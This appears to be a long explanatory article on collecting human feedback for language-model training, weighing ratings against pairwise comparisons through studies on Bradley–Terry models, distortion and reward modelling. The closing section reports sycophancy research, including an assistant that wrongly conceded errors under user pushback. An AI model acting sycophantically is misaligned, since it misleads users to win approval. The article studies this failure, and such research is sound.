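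Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did in all three tasks. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, comparisons reached 0.547 for distances and scores reached 0.085. For spelling mistakes, the figures were 0.277 and 0.129. Comparisons can thus give a better order without giving better values. The rescaling also gave the program the size of the gap between the best and worst items, which comparisons don't provide.

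The error in scores estimated from comparisons also depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose they compare funny eulogies with each other and solemn ones with each other, but only one funny eulogy with one solemn one. The estimated difference between the two groups then depends on that single pair. With this design, the bound on the total error grows with the cube of the number of items, but it grows only with the square if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly.

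### What if comparisons are biased too?

These formulas include random noise but no bias. Ji and colleagues added bias, and proved the strongest theoretical result in favour of comparisons. Their setting is simpler than training a language model. The prompts, possible answers and judgements are all fixed, and an algorithm has to use the judgements to pick the best answer to each prompt. As a precaution, it marks down answers that few people have judged.

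In this setting, if a rater's average scores are the squares of the true rewards, the shortfall in reward after n ratings shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4). With n unbiased comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it shrinks like 1/n^(1/2). Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons, but at least sixteen times as many ratings. If the noise in the ratings is also more complicated than a bell curve, and people have rarely rated some answers, the algorithm may never find the best answers.

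This advantage disappears when the comparisons have the same bias as the ratings. Ji and colleagues show this for one prompt with two possible answers, using ordinary additive noise in the ratings:

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25 × σ²

Average ratings here lie between 0 and 1, and σ² is the variance of their noise. If σ² is 4 or less, ratings always need fewer judgements than comparisons. A σ² of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, twice the length of the scale, so in practice ratings would nearly always need fewer judgements.

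The theorem gives comparisons an advantage only if they are assumed to be less biased than ratings. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue from the success of methods such as InstructGPT's that people's comparisons probably are less biased in practice. That inference is weak because OpenAI didn't train a matching model on ratings. InstructGPT's success shows that training on comparisons can work, but ratings might have worked just as well.

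### Two ways to judge translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) did train matching models on ratings and comparisons. They took 400 pairs of German-to-English machine translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations individually from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the pairs, with the option of no preference. Some items appeared twice to measure each person's consistency.

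The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. People agreed about equally on ratings (0.231) and comparisons (0.239). Standardising each person's ratings raised agreement on them to 0.282, so some of the disagreement had come from people using the scale differently.

People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing (alpha of 0.51) than when rating (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant with so few raters. They also found comparing only slightly easier than rating, at 5.7 versus 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

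Even if comparing makes people more consistent with themselves, it didn't make the raters agree more with each other. Their comments suggest this was because they found it hard to choose between translations that were similar or similarly bad. When one translation has a wrong word and the other has clumsy grammar, one person may always mind the wrong word more and another may always mind the grammar more, so both will repeat their own choices and keep disagreeing with each other.

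Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons. They used each to train a translation system and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Both reward models were weak, and their scores had a rank correlation with an independent measure of quality of only 0.22 when trained on ratings and 0.13 when trained on comparisons.

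Ratings probably had this advantage because they carried more information, not because people gave them more reliably. When Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with feedback that a program calculated from the correct translations, the results were 28.2 for scores and 27.8 for comparisons, about the same gap as with human feedback. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, error-free comparisons were easier to learn from than error-free scores on the robotics tasks, so which format is better for learning also depends on the task.

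The organisers of an annual machine translation contest, now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), have twice changed how judges evaluate translations. In 2007 judges scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original's meaning they kept). The judges also ranked several translations of the same sentence. Agreement was about 0.25 for fluency, 0.23 for adequacy and 0.37 for ranking, measured by kappa, which again runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. These figures understate how well judges agreed on scores, because a 3 and a 4 for the same translation counted as complete disagreement. The contest nevertheless relied on ranking for most of the following decade.

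In 2017 the organisers made scoring the official method again, but judges now scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100, and the organisers standardised each judge's scores before averaging them. They also mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded judges who didn't give these lower scores. Rankings had shown which systems were better than others, but not whether any of them were good. In a trial the year before, ranking and the new scoring method had put the systems in nearly the same order.

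Evaluating translation systems in a contest is easier than scoring outputs to train a model. A contest averages each system's scores over hundreds of sentences, so random errors mostly cancel, whereas training requires a usable score for every output.

### Many comparisons, many readers

Some schools have moved from marking essays against a scheme to comparative judgement, in which teachers read two essays at a time and say which is better. A program then fits a scale to their choices with a model like Bradley–Terry. The scale can be very reliable, meaning that another group of teachers would produce nearly the same one.

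This takes many comparisons. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 such assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two essays, reaching 0.70 for 100 essays takes 500 to 700 comparisons. Teachers therefore do 1,000 to 1,400 readings, compared with 200 when two markers each score every essay.

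Much of the reliability of comparative judgement may therefore come from averaging over many readers. Scores would also be more reliable if ten teachers marked each essay. Some early results also overstated reliability, because the program chose pairs of essays that seemed close in quality. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed with simulations that choosing pairs this way inflates the usual measure of reliability.

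How well people agree on comparisons also depends on what they are comparing and how. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites an earlier project in which labellers agreed on 72% of summary comparisons. Researchers on that project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest.

In their own study, six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries for each of 500 documents, with an average kappa of 0.59. When a new screen let them highlight words and asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, kappa fell to 0.46. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 documents, perhaps because the annotators had got used to the screen. Since the screen and the task changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. But the drop of 0.13 is much larger than the difference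 between ratings and comparisons found by Kreutzer and colleagues, who used a different measure and task.

### The same answers, judged twice

If scores and comparisons measured the same thing and differed only in noise, they should mostly favour the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked this with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. People rated single answers from 1 to 7, and people also compared pairs of the same answers, with the option of calling them equal. For 500 pairs, the ratings and the comparisons gave different verdicts 59.4% of the time. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the figure was 58%. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the wrong way round, so 58% sometimes appears as the figure for people.)

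Most of the differences between the two formats involve ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a preference and the other a tie. Only 14.2% were reversals, in which the higher-rated answer lost the comparison. Reversals make up about one in three of the pairs for which both formats produced a preference.

The 59.4% figure also needs a baseline, because people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between the human ratings and comparisons is 40.6% + 45%/2, or 63.1%. The two results are only roughly comparable, since one involves a majority vote and the other involves two formats. Still, they suggest that people's ratings and comparisons disagree about as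 much as two sets of comparisons do, and that much of the 59.4% is disagreement that would occur even within a single format.

Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may still come from the format. Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain a few of their choices. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull. People rating the answers marked the dense one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. The paper also describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favoured dense answers and people making comparisons cared more about accuracy.

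The psychologist Christopher Hsee had studied reversals like these in the 1990s. In one experiment, he asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered about $24 for the first and $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second.

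Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary (separate evaluation) rely mostly on the condition of its cover. When people see both (joint evaluation), they can compare the numbers of entries and give them more weight. The ranking can therefore differ between separate and joint evaluation even if nobody makes a random error.

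The same could happen with eulogies. A reader may not notice that a eulogy has only two specific memories until she reads another with six, but she would notice a mistake in the grandmother's name without a comparison. Comparisons would then give more weight to the memories, and less to the mistake, than separate ratings would. Hsee didn't test chatbot answers, and Bansal and colleagues didn't test his explanation, so we don't know how much of the 59.4% it explains.

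When separate ratings and comparisons disagree, a developer has reasons to trust either one. Separate ratings are closer to how people use a chatbot, since they usually see only one answer to a question. But comparing answers can reveal an important fault. For example, a patient reading an answer about her blood thinner won't notice that it omits a warning she has never heard of, unless she sees another answer that includes it.

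Whether people rate answers or compare them can change which training data appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. When people compared the chosen answers with answers from an older OpenAI model, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. But when people rated the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparisons model. A developer who tests only with comparisons could conclude that comparisons make better training data, when part of the advantage comes from the test.

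### A matched test of reward models

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran a larger test with current methods at NVIDIA. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and scored each on several qualities, including helpfulness. They then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team used these scores and comparisons of the same answers to train reward models, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

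The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score. The model trained by regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 91.5%. A third model was trained on the comparisons, with a pair marked "much better" counting three times as much as one marked "slightly better", and reached 92.7%.

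Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgements. The overall figures support this, but the differences are larger on individual categories and go in both directions. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored higher than regression on mathematics and code (97.9% against 95.8%) and lower on difficult conversations (80.3% against 84.2%).

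The test can't show which format people are better at, because the annotators scored both answers before comparing them. Their comparisons may have followed from their scores, and the two were closely correlated (0.90). RewardBench also checks only which answer a model scores higher, so it wouldn't reveal errors in the size of the gap between scores.

Comparing answers revealed differences that the scores had missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. With only five levels, two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is a little better. In early experiments, the team also created comparisons by subtracting scores, but these made poorer training data than real comparisons, much as Shah and colleagues would have predicted.

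The dataset's final comparisons also show more agreement than its helpfulness scores. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, the comparisons reached 0.878 and the scores 0.791. Before filtering, however, the comparisons were at 0.489. The team had three to five people judge most pairs and kept the three most similar judgements for each. It then removed the 10% of pairs on which those three were far apart, which brought kappa to 0.843, and finally the 22% whose average was no preference. Each step removes disagreement, so agreement was bound to rise. The filtering probably makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree because their tastes differ.

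## What information do comparisons leave out?

Suppose that the people who compare outputs never make mistakes, never tire and answer as many questions as a developer asks. Their choices would still leave out three things:

- Whether either output is acceptable. If two answers about the blood thinner both give a dangerous dose, one of them still wins.
- How much better the winner is. Removing a stray comma from a eulogy earns one win, and so does correcting the grandmother's name.
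- How a gain on one prompt weighs against a loss on another. An update might improve a thousand recipes slightly and make ten medical answers much worse. Choices between recipes and choices between medical answers don't show whether that is a good trade.

Data are ordinal if they give only an order, and cardinal if they also give amounts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, work out which amounts a developer needs in order to choose between two models by average reward. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to all rewards on a prompt, but that constant doesn't affect the choice because it adds the same amount to both models' averages. Multiplying every reward on one prompt by ten can reverse the choice, because that prompt then counts ten times as much. The developer therefore needs reward differences measured in the same unit on every prompt.

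### A compromise that never comes first

When comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another, training can settle on the wrong strategy even if every choice is correct. Zhao and colleagues give a small example in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, and the numbers below meet its conditions. Three families ask for a eulogy in almost the same words. The model can't tell what each family would like, so it has to use one strategy for all three. Strategy A is full of jokes, strategy B is solemn, and strategy C is warm with one light story. The table shows the utility, or true value, of each eulogy to each family.

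| | A (jokes) | B (solemn) | C (warm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second family | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third family | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total, but no family likes it best. The first two families prefer A to C and C to B, and the third prefers B to C and C to A.

We can see which strategy training would favour by treating the families as voters and the strategies as candidates. The Borda count, a voting method, gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, C gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and B gets 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so A wins.

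A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula produces the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for the case where comparisons are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up, and the reward model can give each item any score. The fitting program adjusts each item's score until the formula predicts as many wins as the item actually had. The formula predicts more wins for items with higher scores, so the item with the most wins gets the highest score. In our example, the scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. Real data meet these conditions only roughly, since developers don't sample pairs evenly and a reward model gives similar texts similar scores.

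A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose C's eulogy were worth only 0.1 to every family. All the comparisons would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3, less than a sixth of A's, so A would be the right choice. Any voting rule that picks C in the original case would also pick C here.

A model that could tell the families apart would use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3. Comparisons are enough to find the best strategy for each prompt separately, so the failure occurs only when the model has to treat different prompts alike.

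### How large can the loss be?

C's total is only 15% higher than A's. Voting researchers measure such losses as distortion, the utility of the best available choice divided by the utility of the choice made. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, applies this measure to language models and notes that populations with very different preferences can produce identical comparisons. For example, suppose the first two families each valued the jokes at 0.01 and the warm eulogy at 0.009, while the third valued the warm eulogy at 0.99. Every comparison would stay the same, but C would be worth about 50 times as much as A.

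Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They describe a language model as a fixed set of strategies that it learned earlier, and assume that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompt. The comparisons contain no errors, and the developer can have one for every prompt and every pair of strategies. For any such model, and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some set of utilities for which the trained model is worse than the best attainable one by a factor of at least

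constant × √S

where S is the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 makes this bound ten times as large. The bound holds even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, which excludes prompts like the first two in the last example, where every eulogy is nearly worthless.

The theorem also assumes that there are far more prompts than strategies, and more prompts than the model can tell apart. Under the same assumptions, reinforcement learning on the utilities themselves would eventually find the best attainable model, even with noisy measurements. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, wouldn't prevent this loss.

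But the theorem describes a worst case. It guarantees that some harmful set of utilities exists, but not that real tasks resemble it. Nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real language model, so the bound doesn't predict the loss in an actual training run. The assumption that training only selects among existing skills is also disputed, although Zhao and colleagues support it with evidence such as the large gains some models make from reinforcement learning on a single example.

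### Answers that backtrack

Zhao and colleagues think reasoning models use a compromise strategy in practice. These models often backtrack, meaning they return to an earlier step and try something else. Most of the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers served no purpose. But it's hard to predict when a model will need to backtrack, so it may do better by backtracking habitually.

Suppose a direct style solves 70 of 100 problems, and a backtracking style solves the same 70 and another 20. If judges prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, the direct style wins 70 comparisons and loses 20. Both styles fail on the other ten. A reward fitted to these choices would favour the direct style, although the backtracking style solves more problems.

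To test whether judges have this preference, Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both when given the instructions OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT's annotators and when given a brief request to pick the better answer.

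The test supports only part of the argument. Both answers in each pair were correct, so preferring the shorter one was reasonable. No people took part, and the researchers didn't train a model on these preferences to see whether it solved fewer problems. A verifier would also avoid the difficulty in mathematics, because it would give the backtracking style 90 points and the direct style 70. Nobody has such a verifier for the diet argument. A developer could tell annotators not to penalise backtracking, but only after learning that backtracking helps.

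### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always find the model that the developer would prefer. For example, suppose two models differ on two prompts, and the first gives a better medical answer while the second writes a better limerick. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other cares more about the limerick. They provide identical comparisons, so any method that uses only these comparisons has to give both developers the same model, even though they prefer different ones.

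This result shows that training will sometimes select the wrong model, and Zhao and colleagues show how large the loss can be. Both results depend on different models being better on different prompts. If one model had the better answer to every prompt, the comparisons would identify it.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts by following 100 examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that training does trade off some prompts against others. The result doesn't show how much worse the answers got, because a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

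### Do inconsistent choices reveal strength?

A well-known reply to these results is that both proofs assume people always choose the better answer. Real people are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts their inconsistency into gaps between scores.

If the formula holds, this can solve the problem of the three families. Suppose each family chooses according to the usual formula, with the utilities in the table as scores. The first two families then prefer A to C only 52% of the time, because their utilities for A and C differ by just 0.1, while the third prefers C to A 62% of the time. Over all three families, C beats A in 52% of comparisons and has the highest Borda count. But the result depends on how noisy the choices are. If every gap in utility were twenty times as large relative to the noise, C would beat A only 41% of the time and A would win again.

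Zhao and colleagues make three objections to relying on inconsistency. People may not become more inconsistent as the gap gets smaller. Even if they do, the developer has to know the exact relationship in advance, and nobody can check it. Some plausible relationships also leave the problem in place. For example, utility might serve as the strength in the original Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of choosing an answer is its share of the two utilities. If A and B are worth 1 and 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 and 0.02 on another, people choose A two times in three on the first and B two times in three on the second. The comparisons make the strategies look equally good, but A's total is 1.01 and B's is 0.52. Zhao and colleagues prove that training on such choices can lose a factor that grows in proportion to S rather than to its square root. This bound is larger because the utilities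 no longer have to add up to 1 on each prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum give a more intuitive objection. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula therefore gives both pairs about the same reward gap, although the second choice matters far more. Most datasets also record only one choice for each pair, so they can't measure how often people prefer each answer.

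They also asked people to put a value on the difference between two answers, and found that these values don't follow the curve they believe the formula requires. That evidence is less convincing, because the formula describes how judgements of the same pair vary, not how gaps should vary between different pairs.

### What would you pay for a better answer?

To collect these values, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which isn't true of a 5 and a 1 on a five-point scale. Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgements, on prompts and answers from two public datasets. They estimated that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

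Some of the amounts look sensible. One answer to a question about common data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and replacing it with a full answer was worth 6.34. Replacing an adequate explanation of the "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13.

The team then changed DPO to train the gap between two implied rewards to match the stated amount. In one test, people chose which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

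A more realistic test used the new data to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. On new pairs, both methods favoured the answer that people preferred only about half the time (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% with choices). The differences appeared when the team sorted or weighted the pairs:

| | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
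| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the argument predicts, training on amounts somewhat lowered accuracy on style and raised it on substance. But the gain on substance was small, and a language model decided which pairs differed in substance and which in style. The chatbot was also weak. Even with its higher win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, it lost about 94% of the time.

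Nobody actually paid these amounts, and what people say they would pay can differ from what they do pay. A dollar also means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Like standardising ratings, this also removes real differences in how much people have at stake. Each amount measures only the difference between two answers, so it doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

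### When people want different things

Similar conflicts arise when people disagree about the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students about college, trained on its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most students slightly but greatly harms those who need the grant.

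Suppose that leaving out the grant benefits each of 80 students by 1 point and harms each of 20 students by 20 points. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and its fitted score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But the 80 students gain 80 points in total, while the other 20 lose 400. A reward model fitted by regression to accurate ratings would favour the answer that mentions the grant by 3.2 points, the average difference over all 100 students.

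The fitted score doesn't reflect the size of the minority's loss, and would be the same whether each of the 20 students lost 2 points or 2,000. However much a student needs the grant, each of her comparisons counts for at most one win. People with a mild preference choose less consistently, which helps a little, but if the students followed the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the answer without the grant would still win 58% of comparisons.

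Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. Here it is the student's income, but it can also be the instructions an annotator followed. For example, Anthropic asked some annotators to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones. When a reward model is trained on all their choices, the data doesn't show which instructions each person had.

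*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that when people disagree, the Borda count can also fail to pick an option that would beat every other option head to head. Suppose that three readers rank three eulogies A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so B gets the highest reward. If nobody had written C, A would have won. The order of two eulogies can therefore depend on which others are in the dataset.

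This also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the three readers who like A best falsely rank B last, A keeps its 6 points and comes first, because B falls to 4 and C rises only to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from general results about voting.

One proposed reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices. On Anthropic's data, the model detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Marking down answers with a wide range also made it prefer far fewer answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. For the college chatbot, the method could reveal that students disagree about the grant, but a person would still have to decide whose interests should count.

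*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility training can lose when users differ. Its analysis includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has no equivalent in voting theory. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper was the first to quantify RLHF's shortfall as distortion, and its lower bounds apply to any method that learns from comparisons by people who disagree. This doesn't make RLHF a bad method in general. A 2026 follow-up, also co-written by Haghtalab, describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner" (cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026).

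### Ties and grades

The simplest remedy is to let people call two outputs equal. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking annotators to declare a tie unless one output is significantly better. Suppose the three families declare a tie whenever two eulogies differ by 0.2 or less, and each tied eulogy gets half a point. The first two families now declare a tie between A and C. C gets 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 points, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so C, the best strategy, wins.

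However, this rule discards every small improvement, even one that occurs on thousands of prompts. Zhao and colleagues expect the rule to work only for a narrow set of tasks, such as those where it is enough to know whether an output succeeds. A tie also doesn't show whether both outputs were good or both were bad.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs, some of them tied, and the ties had little effect on accuracy. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy on RewardBench went from 76.6% to 76.7% for one model and from 83.2% to 84.9% for the other. When half were ties, both models were slightly less accurate than without ties. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

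Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" provide more information, but developers don't always use it. Liu and colleagues report that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four grades. Meta then treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs with lower grades.

Developers who do use grades have to turn them into numbers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one scheme that gives "slightly better" a weight of 1, "better" 3 and "much better" 10. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses equal steps by default, so three grades get weights of 1, 2 and 3. One "much better" verdict counts as much as ten "slightly better" verdicts in the first scheme and three in the second. The developer, rather than the annotators, therefore decides how much a large improvement counts relative to a small one.

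Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades precisely, for example by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Such a grade can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it measures how many people agree, not how large the improvement is. Nearly everyone would prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, so under this definition it is much more than slightly better. Annotators would also have to guess what other people think.

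In their main experiment, a larger reward model supplied the grades. Using five levels instead of two raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0% for one small model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. The researchers generated these grades to be correct on average, so the gains show what accurate grades could achieve and may not carry over to grades from people.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the boundaries between grades along with the scores, instead of fixing the numbers in advance. A gap in reward might have to exceed 0.5 to count as "better" and 2 to count as "much better". If people consistently call the corrected spelling "slightly better", its gap stays small however many of them agree. This handles Whitfill and Slocum's objection better than plain choices do. The trained models predicted the strength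 of new preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time, which is a fairly lenient test when there are only a few grades.

Grades may still mean different things on different prompts. "Much better" for a limerick isn't necessarily as important as "much better" for a medical answer. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) addresses this by comparing the preferences themselves. For example, the data might record that the preference between two medical answers is stronger than the preference between two limericks. Training then treats the gap between the limericks as a minimum for the gap between the medical answers. This provides some of the missing information about trade-offs between prompts, but one such judgement doesn't show whether the medical gap is twice or a hundred times as large.

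*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach and ignores the sizes of the gaps. It argues that a reward model's scores may put answers in the right order but be wrong about how much better one is than another. GRPO uses those amounts to calculate advantages, so GOPO replaces the scores with ranks. This keeps false gaps from affecting training, but it also discards true ones, so it can't help the 20 students who need the grant.

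### Adding a few scores

Zhao and colleagues consider a small amount of cardinal data the most promising remedy. They cite a result from voting theory that keeping distortion below a constant takes at most a number of scores proportional to (log S)², where S is the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 quadruples this number, while the lower bound on distortion without any scores grows tenfold.

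The scores can be as simple as a mark on especially poor outputs. In the example of the three families, people might mark the jokes unacceptable for the third family and the solemn eulogy unacceptable for the first two. C would then be the only strategy without a mark. The marks also show whether an output is acceptable, which comparisons leave out. But the result assumes that the scores are accurate, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect scores that reflect true utility. Scores also bring back the offsets and drift that comparisons avoid.

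Two methods from 2026 combine ratings with comparisons. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, and estimate that item's score along with the others. A positive rating means the item beat the neutral one. This puts ratings and comparisons on one scale and gives that scale a zero point.

They tested the method on simulated judgements of 100 items. When all the items mattered equally and the pairs were chosen at random, combining ratings and comparisons was no better than using only one. They then made the best items count for much more, used the ratings to decide which items to compare, and made a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating. Under these conditions, combining the two did much better. In the largest test, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted heavily towards the best items, rose from about 0.6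 with either format alone to more than 0.9 with both. The result was almost the same whether they spent 10% or 90% of the budget on comparisons, or anything in between.

That test's budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that asking the same person to rate an item many times is unrealistic. The policy also keeps generating new outputs during training, so most of them would have no ratings.

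*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding the best few items in a large pool on a limited budget. Evaluators can rate an item thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two items. At each step, an algorithm requests the judgement that should most reduce the expected selection error relative to its cost. It can first use ratings to separate good items from bad ones, then rely more on comparisons to order the closest contenders. In simulations, it beat the few existing methods that combine ratings and comparisons.

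Goldberger and Rudi note that ratings, unlike comparisons, contain information about the average quality of the pool. Their algorithm deliberately gives no credit for learning this average, since it doesn't affect which items are best. A developer who planned to use the winning eulogies would still want to know it. If every eulogy in the pool gets the grandmother's name wrong, comparing them with each other won't show that even the best are unfit to read at the funeral.

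## What happens when people prefer the worse answer?

Comparing two answers cancels out a judge's harshness or generosity, but it doesn't give her knowledge she lacks. Suppose a model writes two proofs of the same theorem. One is correct but cramped, and the other is clear but has a false step. Of the people who compare them, 70% miss the false step and prefer the wrong proof. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the wrong proof a score ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the correct one.

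More comparisons make the reward model's estimate more precise but don't correct this error. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.3. With 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89. Taking a majority vote makes the error more common. If one judge picks the wrong proof 70% of the time, the majority of eleven such judges picks it 92% of the time.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. According to the algebra behind DPO, ideal training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model writes the two proofs equally often. If β is 1, the trained policy writes the wrong proof 70% of the time, as often as the judges chose it. If β is 0.1, the odds favor the wrong proof by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the correct one.

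### Standard or evidence

Now suppose that 70% of a family prefer one eulogy to another. Writing a eulogy is a subjective task, so the family's preference can be the standard it has to meet, and the majority hasn't missed an error. When a task is hard to check, such as judging a long proof or the diet argument, people's preference is only evidence about whether the output is correct. The comparisons look the same in both cases, and a reward model fits them in the same way.

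A judge's choice isn't always the right standard, even for a eulogy. The judge may not belong to the family, or may have no real preference until someone asks for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes people giving answers without holding an opinion, or forming one on the spot from the wording of the question. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so averaging would not have cancelled them out.

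### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These assistants are now several generations old, but the study also examined the preferences behind such behaviour.

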